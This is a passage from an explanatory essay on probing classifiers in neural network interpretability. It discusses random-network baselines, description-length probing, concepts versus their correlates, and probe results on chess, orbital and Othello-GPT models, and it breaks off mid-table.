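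Low selectivity is harder to interpret. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising facts about words is part of knowing a language, so it makes little sense to prefer probes that are bad at it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports conflicting results from the two kinds of control. Its method, which gets a language model to output the label, looked like the least selective probe on a control task but the most selective when compared on random networks. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. A representation that clearly identifies each word also makes random word tags easy to learn.

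### Testing against a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. A simple probe used the model's activations on 300 film reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative, and it did so more accurately than chance. The paper also cites similar false findings for other methods, including sparse autoencoders.

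The salmon result disappears once the analysis corrects for the number of comparisons made. The probing result is harder to dismiss, because the activations of a random network really do contain usable information about the review. So the paper proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones rather than with chance. The researcher runs the whole analysis on B random networks and calculates

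p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With B = 100 random networks, a trained network that beats all of them gets p = 1/101, or about 0.01. If five random networks match or beat it, p = 6/101, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three well-known kinds of probing result:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin on 1,000 film reviews, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. The later layers did show a growing advantage.
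- **Parts of speech.** On 500 sentences, only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and by much less than they were better than guessing.
- **Geography.** Earlier work had shown that a linear probe can predict the latitude and longitude of a place from a language model's activations on its name. In a small model called Pythia-160m, the word vectors alone gave an r² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations above guessing. Sending them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did beat the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations.

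The geography result still holds, but most of the readable geography was already in the word vectors before any layer had processed them. The trained layers preserved it and improved it slightly. The result is still evidence of learning, since the word vectors were trained too, but it is much weaker evidence that the layers build a map of the world.

BERT's failure to beat random networks on sentiment does not show that it has no representation of sentiment. With 1,000 reviews, the test could have missed a modest advantage. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech. The information is present in the other layers, but much of it was already readable from the word vectors.

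### Which probe should researchers use?

One response is to keep the probe simple. Hewitt and Liang found linear probes the most selective of those they tried, and cutting a larger probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help. But even a simple probe can use what the random layers compute. The probe in the worked example was linear and still got a perfect score.

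Another response is to measure how hard it is to extract the labels from the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine that Alice and Bob can both see the activations, but only Alice knows the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label predicted with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits and one predicted with probability 0.1 takes 3.3.

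Bob does not have Alice's probe, so the bits needed to communicate it also count. In the simpler of two versions, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to encode the next batch, and they retrain on everything sent so far, repeating this until Bob has all the labels. A probe that needs a lot of data predicts the early batches poorly, so encoding them takes many bits and the total is large even if the probe's final accuracy is high. The other version directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and the results of the two versions mostly agreed.

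The number of bits needed to send the labels separates trained and untrained networks much better than accuracy does. For parts of speech, probes on ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% after training and 95.7% with random weights. Sending the labels took 192 kilobits with the trained network and 294 with the random one, about 50% more. Accuracy was also misleading on ELMo's word vectors, where a probe scored higher on the control task than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), even though the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173.

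Probes scored by description length still need an untrained baseline. With ELMo's word vectors alone, the first set of part-of-speech labels took 462 kilobits to encode. Adding random layers reduced this to 294 kilobits, and adding trained layers instead reduced it to 192. So random mixing of neighbouring words accounts for 168 of the 270 kilobits that the trained layers saved.

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train rather than a simple one. If probing is meant to measure how much information the activations hold about a concept, any probe gives only a lower bound, because a better one might extract more. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the concept in the activations and one that learns to compute it from them.

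Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the same reasoning undermines probing as a way to study networks. By the data processing inequality, a perfect probe would find the same amount of information in BERT as in the original sentence, so it would teach us about language but not about BERT. Their experiments also show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT contains at least as much information as these vectors, but their best probes extracted more from BERT in only five of eleven languages. They conclude that researchers should find a rigorous way to measure how easy information is to extract.

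Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but nobody would call the two equally useful. They conclude that the goal of probing isn't to measure mutual information, and that the choice of probe is a hypothesis about the form in which the information is available.

In chess, a sufficiently powerful probe could probably compute Stockfish's concepts from the raw board, so we would learn nothing about the network from its success. A linear probe is more informative, but its score still has to be compared with the score of a linear probe on an untrained network.

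*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) replaces the trained probe with *manifold capacity*, which is higher when two classes stay separable after the activations are projected onto fewer random dimensions. The study tracked language models as they worked through logic puzzles step by step. Capacity for each intermediate result jumped just before the model wrote it down and soon fell again, while probe accuracy stayed high long afterwards. Capacity is therefore a better guide than probe accuracy to when a model is working on something. It doesn't depend on how a probe was trained, but it still needs a baseline, because random layers can also make classes easier to separate, as the unit h did.

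### What subtracting the baseline establishes

As with AlphaZero, a rise over the untrained score shows that training made the concept easier to decode with this type of probe. The untrained network has the same architecture, inputs and number of activations, so none of these can explain the rise. One random network is not quite enough, since another might score slightly higher or lower, but running several takes little compute because they need no training.

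Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's can understate what training added, because the two networks may make different parts of the concept readable. Suppose 70 of 100 positions are quiet and 30 are sharp. The probe on the untrained network gets only the quiet ones right, while the probe on the trained network gets 40 quiet ones and all the sharp ones right. Both score 70, so the difference is zero. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on both sets of activations together and subtracts the score of a probe trained on the baseline alone. Hewitt and colleagues used word vectors as the baseline. Simple subtraction had suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word vectors fades.

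An early checkpoint can also serve as a baseline, but it shows only what training changed after that point. The result depends heavily on which checkpoint is used. Many of AlphaZero's concepts became readable soon after 32,000 training steps, so subtracting the scores at 16,000 steps would leave most of the rise, while subtracting those at 128,000 would probably remove much of it. In Conneau and colleagues' translation networks, most probe scores levelled off early while the translations kept improving. A concept whose score doesn't rise late in training may be one that the network learned early and has relied on ever since.

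A gain of zero does not mean that a network ignores a concept. In the two-bit example, suppose training leaves the random unit h unchanged but teaches the next layer to compute a + 1.286b − 2.857h and act on the result. A probe on a, b and h scores 1 before and after training, so the gain is zero, yet the network's output now depends entirely on whether exactly one bit is 1. Similarly, a probe can read the difference in pawns from a chess program's raw input, but that does not show that strong programs ignore it.

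A large gain over an untrained network also doesn't show that the trained network learned the concept the researcher had in mind. Suppose self-play teaches a network to detect how many enemy pieces can reach the squares around the king. Stockfish's king safety score will usually be bad when that number is high, so a probe for king safety will improve sharply during training, even if the network represents only the count. Comparing it with an untrained network can't reveal the mistake, because the untrained network has learned neither the count nor king safety.

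## Can a probe tell an expert's concept from a close correlate?

A *correlate* of a concept is a different feature that usually goes along with it in the data tested. One correlate of king safety is the number of enemy pieces that can reach the squares around the king. Networks do pick up features like this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them.

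### Two networks with the same score

Suppose experts label whether the king is safe in 1,000 positions from human games, and they label half of them safe. Network A has an activation for the experts' concept, but the activation is wrong in a random 5% of positions. Network B has an activation for a different feature, which happens to match the experts' labels in 95% of positions. A probe for king safety scores 95% on either network.

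Testing on positions held back from training can't distinguish the two networks if those positions also come from human games. Both probes would score about 95% again, and adding a million more positions would only make that estimate more precise.

The networks' scores differ when the positions come from another source. Suppose B's own games often reach positions that people rarely reach, and its feature matches the experts' judgments in only 700 of 1,000 such positions. A's errors are random, so its score should stay the same.

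| Test positions | Probe on A | Probe on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from human games | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 from the network's own games | 95% | 70% |
| The 50 from human games where B's feature and the experts disagree | about 95% | 0% |

The errors on human games are also a clue, because A's are scattered while B's 50 errors have something in common. But somebody has to notice what they share, which is hard if no player has a name for it. AlphaZero's largest errors may be such a clue, since they came in positions where pieces were being exchanged. McGrath and colleagues plausibly attribute them to Stockfish's formula, but a network that had learned a correlate of Stockfish's score could produce a similar cluster.

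### Does a high score mean that the task required the concept?

King safety matters for winning, so one could argue that a network that wins and has a high probe score for king safety presumably learned that concept rather than a close correlate. This argument assumes that a high score is a sign that the task called for the concept.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that assumption. They trained small language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one version only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, about 70,000 of them, so that tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained another version on the same number of ordinary pairs. They then trained probes on both versions to tell past from present tense in new sentences. In one design, the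 probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% on the network trained on ordinary pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The gaps were also under one percentage point when probes had to tell whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from word vectors that had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, the scores for tense fell to about 63%, but again they were almost the same whether or not tense could help with the task. One weakness is that they sorted sentences with automatic rules that matched the probing labels for tense only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through.

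In one artificial task, a network had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. Probes could detect the c well above chance even though it was pure noise, though less well in smaller networks. Detecting a concept with a probe is therefore not evidence that the network needed that particular concept, even though AlphaZero surely needs something like king safety.

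### Why probes lean on correlates

If a network encodes a concept noisily and also encodes a correlate, a probe for the concept will often give some weight to the correlate, because doing so can correct some of the probe's errors. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can rely on a correlate even when the concept's own activations are enough for a perfect score.

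The proof concerns probes that leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. Suppose activation c carries the concept, activation m carries the correlate, and the training data contains four kinds of position:

| c | m | King | Using c alone | Using 0.5c + 0.5m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | safe | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | safe | 3 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | unsafe | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | 1 | unsafe | −3 | −1 |

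Both probes classify everything correctly, since a positive sum means "safe". A position's distance from the dividing line is the size of its sum divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1 for c alone and √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 for the mixture. The closest positions are therefore at distance 1 with c alone and about 1.41 with the mixture, so training favours the mixture. For a new position with c = 1 and m = −1, the concept's activation correctly indicates a safe king, but the mixture gives 0, which indicates neither class.

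A probe that separates two classes by the widest gap will use a correlate as well as the concept whenever the correlate correctly classifies the hardest training examples, those closest to the dividing line the probe would use with the concept alone. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a yes-or-no probe, approaches this widest gap if it runs long enough on data that a line can separate. The proof of this does not cover probes that minimise squared error, such as the sparse probes on AlphaZero, but those can still use a correlate to compensate for noise.

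If probes rely on whatever goes along with a concept in the data, changing the data should change the probe. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested this by applying the same methods to a scene-classifying network with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. One method labels each activation with the concept it responds to most. Of 123 activations, 60 got very different labels from the two collections, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

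Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each collection and compared their weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was below 0.1, although the probes detected their concepts reasonably well. The researchers suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. The low similarity does not by itself show that the probes detect different things, because very different weights can give nearly the same predictions when many activations carry overlapping information. Testing each probe on the other collection would have been more informative.

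In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tried to measure how much of a probe's score can come from correlates. They trained ordinary probes for 148 kinds of object on an image network. For each object, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, and trained a second probe with these false alarms as its positive examples. Although the second probe was trained without any labelled examples of the object, it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe and 50% for guessing.

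The experiment shows that a probe can score well even when all its positive training examples are wrong. It doesn't show that correlates account for 24 of the 31 points above chance, because the first probe chose the second one's training images. Whatever the first probe had learned about real horses would have influenced which images it misclassified as horses. A cow, for example, shares many real features with a horse.

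Results are better when the training data contains enough cases where the two features differ. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences labelled for tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and made pairs of these properties increasingly correlated in the probes' training data. The probes' ability to identify each property held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and declined beyond that. In the two-network example, agreement on 95% of balanced positions amounts to a correlation of 0.9, so we should expect probes to perform worse there.

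Researchers can also whiten the activations, as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) recommends. Whitening transforms activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. This could help a probe find a concept that the network contains alongside a correlate, but it can't help with network B, which contains only the correlate.

### Choosing positions where the features disagree

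The most direct remedy is to test the probe where the concept and its correlate differ. Kumar and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on those examples and comparing it with the accuracy of a probe trained on data in which the correlate never varies. On a test set with 500 positions where the features agree and 500 where they disagree, probe accuracy would be about 95% for network A and 50% for network B.

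Researchers should also retrain the probe on a set where the correlate doesn't predict the label, because the original probe can fail there for two reasons. If the network contains both features and the original probe used the correlate, a retrained probe can find the expert's concept. If the network contains only the correlate, the retrained probe will perform at chance.

This works only for correlates that somebody has thought of. A researcher can rule out the piece count by finding or building positions where the king is safe even though many pieces can reach it, but every other correlate remains, including any that chess players have no word for. Positions built to separate features may also be so strange that a network's activations become unreliable, in which case even A would do worse.

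Testing on the network's own games avoids having to name the correlate. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly recommend choosing probe data that resembles the network's training data. Repeating the AlphaZero study on self-play positions instead of human games would be easy, since code calculates every concept, and anyone could do it with Leela.

The score could also drop because the activations are noisier in unfamiliar positions or because the probe's weights fit human games too closely. Retraining the probe on self-play positions would address only the second problem. If the score stayed high, that would be good evidence against any correlate that diverges from the concept in self-play, but no evidence against one that diverges only elsewhere, such as in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces.

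### Giving the network a new task

Another approach is to test how the network generalises on a new task that depends on the concept. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that if probes can read several different descriptions of the world from a network, probing can't show which one the network uses. So they *fine-tune* the network, continuing its training on a small amount of data for the new task, and look at how it generalises. If the network organises its inputs by the concept, it should generalise from those few examples according to the concept.

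Their main example is planetary motion. Kepler could predict orbits by describing them as ellipses, but Newton explained them with a force that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' coordinates, and it predicted the next position with an r² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

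The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force in thousands of simulated systems, then had a program search for a short formula that matched the model's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. When a simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law.

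The board game Othello gives a second example of what a network might learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on lists of moves and then fine-tuned one to output the full board. The board it produced was often wrong but frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. Distinguishing between boards with the same legal moves does little to help a network predict moves, so the set of legal moves is a good enough correlate for its training task. The researchers also fine-tuned networks on small new tasks and measured how consistently they gave the same answer for move lists that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer (the type of network also used for orbits) scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71.

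Fine-tuning changes the network, however, so it may destroy what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment using a linear probe, which left the network unchanged. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. All the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and the researchers argue that this led the network to discard information about speed and distance. That objection applies more to the test on our solar system than to the test on thousands of simulated systems, where the stars' masses varied.

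Does a correlation of 0.91 show that the network had learned Newton's law after all? A probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, but the orbit comparison did not include an untrained network. There is also an obvious correlate. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trained their own networks on simpler orbits and varied how many past positions each could see:

| Past positions visible | r² for the shape of the ellipse | r² for the force |
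|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a long context fits ellipses, as Kepler did, while one with a short context calculates forces. If they are right, a probe for force still reaches an r² of about 0.9 on the network that fits ellipses. This is not surprising, because every star in their simulations has the same mass and sits at the same point, so a planet's position alone determines its acceleration. Internò and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an r² of at most 0.83. A network that doesn't use force might therefore score at least as high, though the comparison is rough because the networks and data differ.

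Their conclusion also rests on probes, although comparing two rival concepts in the same network is a clear improvement on testing one. They suggest that Vafa and colleagues' network failed partly because it received coordinates as thousands of separate symbols and never learned well which symbols stood for nearby places. This explanation, if correct, does not change the finding that the network failed.

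Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between reading a quantity from a network and the network using it. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, a study of planetary motion, they trained networks to make physical quantities easier to read, but this did not necessarily improve long-range forecasts.

Passing a fine-tuning test would be better evidence than a probe score if an untrained network fails the same test. Otherwise, the network may have learned the concept from the new data. This probably happened in Internò and colleagues' test on a simulation of exploding stars. Fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71 with the true energy, although the original network predicted the explosion badly and a probe found almost nothing. Failing the test is harder to interpret, because the network may have lacked the concept or lost it during fine-tuning.

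### When is an activation about king safety?

Researchers can test a probe on only finitely many positions, and two yes-or-no concepts that agree on all of them can still differ on any position left out. If just 20 positions are left out, there are about a million (2²⁰) ways to label them, and each gives a different concept that fits the test perfectly. Almost all of these concepts are arbitrary lists that no network would plausibly learn, so this is not a reason to distrust every probe. But a few will be simple features that happen to agree with the expert's concept in ordinary play, and a perfect score can't rule those out.

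The philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls them information, use and misrepresentation. The activations must carry information about the property. The system must use that information to perform its task, which researchers usually test by removing or altering the information inside the network. And the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property.

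A probe tests only the first criterion, and network B meets it. B's activation agrees with the experts on 95% of human positions, so it carries a lot of information about king safety. If B uses that activation to choose moves, it arguably meets the second criterion too, since it benefits from information about king safety without having the concept. A and B differ on the third criterion. The probe counts an error whenever either network's activation indicates "safe" for a king in danger, but A's activation is then wrong about king safety, while B's may be entirely correct about something else.

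Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* considers it redundant for identifying beliefs. But an account based only on information has trouble explaining mistakes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it *is* so, which would make misrepresentation impossible.

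The third criterion seems worth keeping because it suggests a test for telling a concept from its correlate. Researchers can examine how the network plays in positions where its activation indicates danger but the experts see none. If it loses games by wasting moves on defending a king that nobody can attack, the activation is probably a faulty version of the experts' concept. If defending turns out to be the best move, it is more natural to conclude that the activation represents something the experts have missed than to call it a mistake about king safety.

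## Does a low probe score show that a representation is alien?

A high probe score doesn't prove that a network shares a human concept, because the probe may be detecting a correlate of that concept. Some researchers argue from low scores that a network has moved away from human concepts, because probes can no longer find them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found that six human concepts became harder to detect in the deeper layers of a strong chess network, and concluded that those layers "drift toward alien representations".

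### Six concepts in a grandmaster-level network

The network comes from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). It has 270 million adjustable weights and learned from 10 million games in which the engine Stockfish 16 had evaluated the moves. It does not search ahead, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess. It is a transformer, which processes its input as a sequence of symbols called tokens, and here the tokens spell out the position and then a candidate move. Each of the 18 layers produces 1,024 activations for each of 79 tokens.

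Lomasov and colleagues took their labels from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 chess positions for each of 15 themes. They used six themes: control of the centre, pawn play in the centre, open files and diagonals, knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away), and pawn advances on either side of the board. They also collected 240 positions from Chess960 games, 40 for each concept, and had players rated above 2200 label them. Chess960 shuffles the starting pieces, so memorised openings are of no use.

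The researchers trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The first was a *concept vector*, a list of weights chosen so that positions with the concept get a higher weighted sum than positions without it. The second was logistic regression. Both used only the activations at the token for the move the network chose. The third was a small neural network that used the activations at all 79 tokens. All three had a sparsity penalty, as the AlphaZero probes did.

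In layers 2 and 5, accuracy was mostly between 70% and 85%. By layer 15 it had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%. Guessing would score 50% if half the positions have the concept. The researchers also tested the probes on Chess960. The table gives the averages over the six concepts.

| Probe | Trained and tested on ordinary chess (%) | Trained on ordinary chess, tested on Chess960 (%) | Trained and tested on Chess960 (%) |
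|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 82.1 | 73.9 | 72.0 |
| Logistic regression | 76.5 | 69.3 | 65.3 |
| Neural network | 62.5 | 55.1 | 59.5 |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess much as people do, while the deeper layers abandon human concepts because doing so helps the network win. They also conclude, because accuracy drops on Chess960, that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on an understanding of the concepts.

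### What does the fall between layers show?

The argument holds only if the early layers learned human concepts. But early layers are close to the input, and probes often score high on untrained networks too. Lomasov and colleagues did not probe an untrained copy of the network or the raw input, so we can't tell how much of the 85% came from training.

There is reason to suspect that much of the probes' accuracy did not come from the network's grasp of strategy. As jomega explains in *Strategic Test Suite (STS)*, a post on Lichess, the suite was made to test chess engines, and each position comes with a best move. In a position about advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn, the best move is presumably often an advance of one of those pawns. The linear probes read the activations at the chosen move's own token, and an early layer probably still holds much of the information about which move it is.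 A probe could therefore score well just by recognising a pawn move. Training a probe on the move alone would be a quick way to check this.

Lomasov and colleagues also treat depth as if it were skill. They write that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but they compared layers of one network, not weaker and stronger networks. Every move the network chooses depends on its early layers as well as its late ones. By layer 15, the network is close to its final task, which is to rate one move. How good a move is and whether it loses a pawn are human concepts, and neither was among the six concepts tested. A layer that no longer represented any of the six could still represent many concepts that any club player would recognise.

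The result supports a narrower claim, that these six labels become harder to decode with these probes between the early layers and layer 15. The decline appears for all six concepts and all three probes, so it is probably not just noise.

### Too few positions

Each theme had 100 positions, with a fifth held back for testing, so each probe learned from about 80 examples of its concept. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 training positions for every concept in AlphaZero. If Lomasov and colleagues paired the 80 examples with 80 positions lacking the concept, a linear probe had 160 positions and 1,024 weights to fit. With fewer examples than weights, a linear probe can almost always fit any training labels perfectly, even random ones. Many sets of weights then fit the training data equally well, and only the penalty determines which set the probe learns. This is a bigger problem when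 a concept is spread over many activations, which may be more common in deep layers.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues estimate in *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) that about 40,000 examples are needed to guarantee that a linear probe on 4,096 activations comes within 5 percentage points of the best possible accuracy. A real guarantee would need far more data, because their calculation undercounts the possible probes. It multiplies the number of weights by the number of values each can take, when it should raise the number of values to the power of the number of weights. Probes usually do much better than worst-case guarantees, but 160 examples is still very few.

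The study's results are good evidence that its probes missed information. The neural network probe is the most flexible of the three, and could copy the logistic regression probe exactly by ignoring every token except the move's. Yet it averaged 62.5% on ordinary chess, where logistic regression averaged 76.5%. The simpler probe's higher score shows that the information was in the activations, so the neural network probe scored lower because of how it was trained. It most likely had too little data, though the penalty may have contributed. Since a probe can score about 62% even when the information is present, the similar scores at layer 15 can't establish that the concepts have disappeared.

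### Did the network fail on Chess960, or the probe?

The abstract gives the drop on Chess960 as 10–20%. In the full results, probes trained on ordinary chess lost between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points of accuracy, and 7.6 on average. If each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of the individual drops could be noise. But accuracy fell for every concept, so some real drop is likely.

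A real drop still doesn't show that the network failed to recognise the concepts. The probe was trained on ordinary positions, where knight outposts occur alongside typical pawn formations and king placements, and it may have learned to rely on those. It would then do worse on Chess960 even if the network represented outposts equally well in both games. Different people also chose and labelled the two sets of positions, and they may have disagreed about what counts as controlling the centre.

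Training new probes on Chess960 did not settle the matter. Logistic regression did worse this way for all six concepts, and Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to parse. But the drop could also come from a lack of training data, since the new probes had only about 32 examples of each concept, while the old ones had at least 80. The researchers could have separated these explanations by training probes on 32 ordinary positions and measuring how far accuracy fell.

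How the network plays is better evidence of whether it relies on memorised patterns. Lomasov and colleagues say that its play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, which suggests some reliance on familiar positions. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a weaker network of the same size and got mixed results. In Chess960, 99.4% of its moves were legal and its Lichess rating was 1571, compared with 1550 in ordinary chess. But in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it fell from third place in ordinary chess to fifth in Chess960.

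Mészáros and colleagues think the two results differ because human opponents also can't use their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move in either game. So this network depended on familiar positions to some extent, but perhaps about as much as its human opponents did, in which case that dependence would be a poor reason to call it alien.

### Ways to miss a concept that is there

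AlphaZero's probe scores fell in late layers too. Probes predicted Stockfish's scores for threats and material imbalance best from an early layer of the well-trained network, and much less accurately from later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero either uses these quantities for further calculations and then discards them, or re-encodes them in a form that a linear probe can't read. They did not take the drop to mean that the later layers were alien.

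We should expect a network with limited room in each layer to discard information it no longer needs. For example, whether an enemy bishop attacks the queen matters for choosing a move, but once a layer has computed that a certain move loses the queen, later layers may need only that conclusion. The same applies to Lomasov and colleagues' network. On this reading, a concept that probes detect less well in deeper layers may be one that the network has relied on.

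The sparsity penalty is another cause of low scores. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of activations, one for each square, that are positive if the opponent's queen stands there and can be captured. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where this happens often. To see how much that can matter, suppose each such activation is 1 or 0, and let λ again be the strength of the penalty. If the queen can be captured on a given square in a share f of positions, the best weight for that square (leaving out the constant b) is

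w = 1 − λ/(2f), or zero if this is negative

McGrath and colleagues tried values of the penalty strength λ up to 0.01 for concepts with a range of values. At 0.01, the probe gives a square no weight if the queen can be captured there in 0.5% of positions or fewer. Suppose the queen can be captured on one square in 4% of positions, and on each of ten others in 0.4%. The first square gets a weight of 0.875 and the others get zero, so the probe misses half of the captures. Its r² is about 0.45, even though the activations contain the concept perfectly. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty lowers scores most for pawn concepts, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces.

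A network can also contain all the parts of a concept but weight them differently. Suppose a and b measure two kinds of threat, are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Stockfish's total is 3a + b, while a layer of the network stores only a + 3b. The correlation between the totals is 0.6, so a probe gets an r² of 0.36. This resembles two grandmasters who see the same threats but disagree about which is more serious. The low score occurs only if the layer no longer stores a and b separately. If both were readable, the probe could weight them the way Stockfish does and get an r² of 1.

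Something like this may explain why AlphaZero scored fairly low on threats in general, while probes for specific threats, such as capturing a queen or giving checkmate, did well. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaZero valued the threats differently or whether the penalty had hidden part of the information. The clearest disagreement with Stockfish was over the exchanges that produced the largest errors in predicting its overall score. In all twelve of the extreme cases where the prediction favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen.

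### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

The best-documented case of a misleading low score comes from Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move, using only lists of moves from 20 million random games. It was never given a board or the rules. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on ordinary test games was still 0.02%, so the network had not just memorised games.

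Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 79.6% right. Always answering "empty" would get 53%, and identifying every occupied square correctly but guessing its colour at random would get 76.5%. The same kind of probe scored between 71% and 73% on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. The reasoning that Lomasov and colleagues applied to chess would imply that Othello-GPT hardly represents the colours of the discs and must pick its moves in a way foreign to human players.

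A probe with one hidden layer scored 98.3% on the trained network and no more than about 75% on the untrained one. Because this probe might have computed some of the answer itself, Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the information the probe extracted. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the network finish its calculation. Then they compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both wrong moves and missing ones. Over 1,000 boards, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was using the colours of the discs there too.

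Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explains why linear probes had missed Othello-GPT's representations of the board. Some of the network's units responded on alternate moves. One was active on odd-numbered moves if square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves if the colours were reversed. Nanda realised that the network records pieces as "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as "black" and "white".

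Let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour is then t × m, with 1 for black and −1 for white, because m equals t for a black disc and −t for a white one. No weighted sum of t and m gives the colour, as in the earlier example of whether exactly one of two bits is 1. A hidden layer can compute the product, and Li and colleagues' more flexible probe had probably learned to do this.

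Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then trained linear probes with the new labels:

| Probe | Labels | Best layer of the trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| One hidden layer | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
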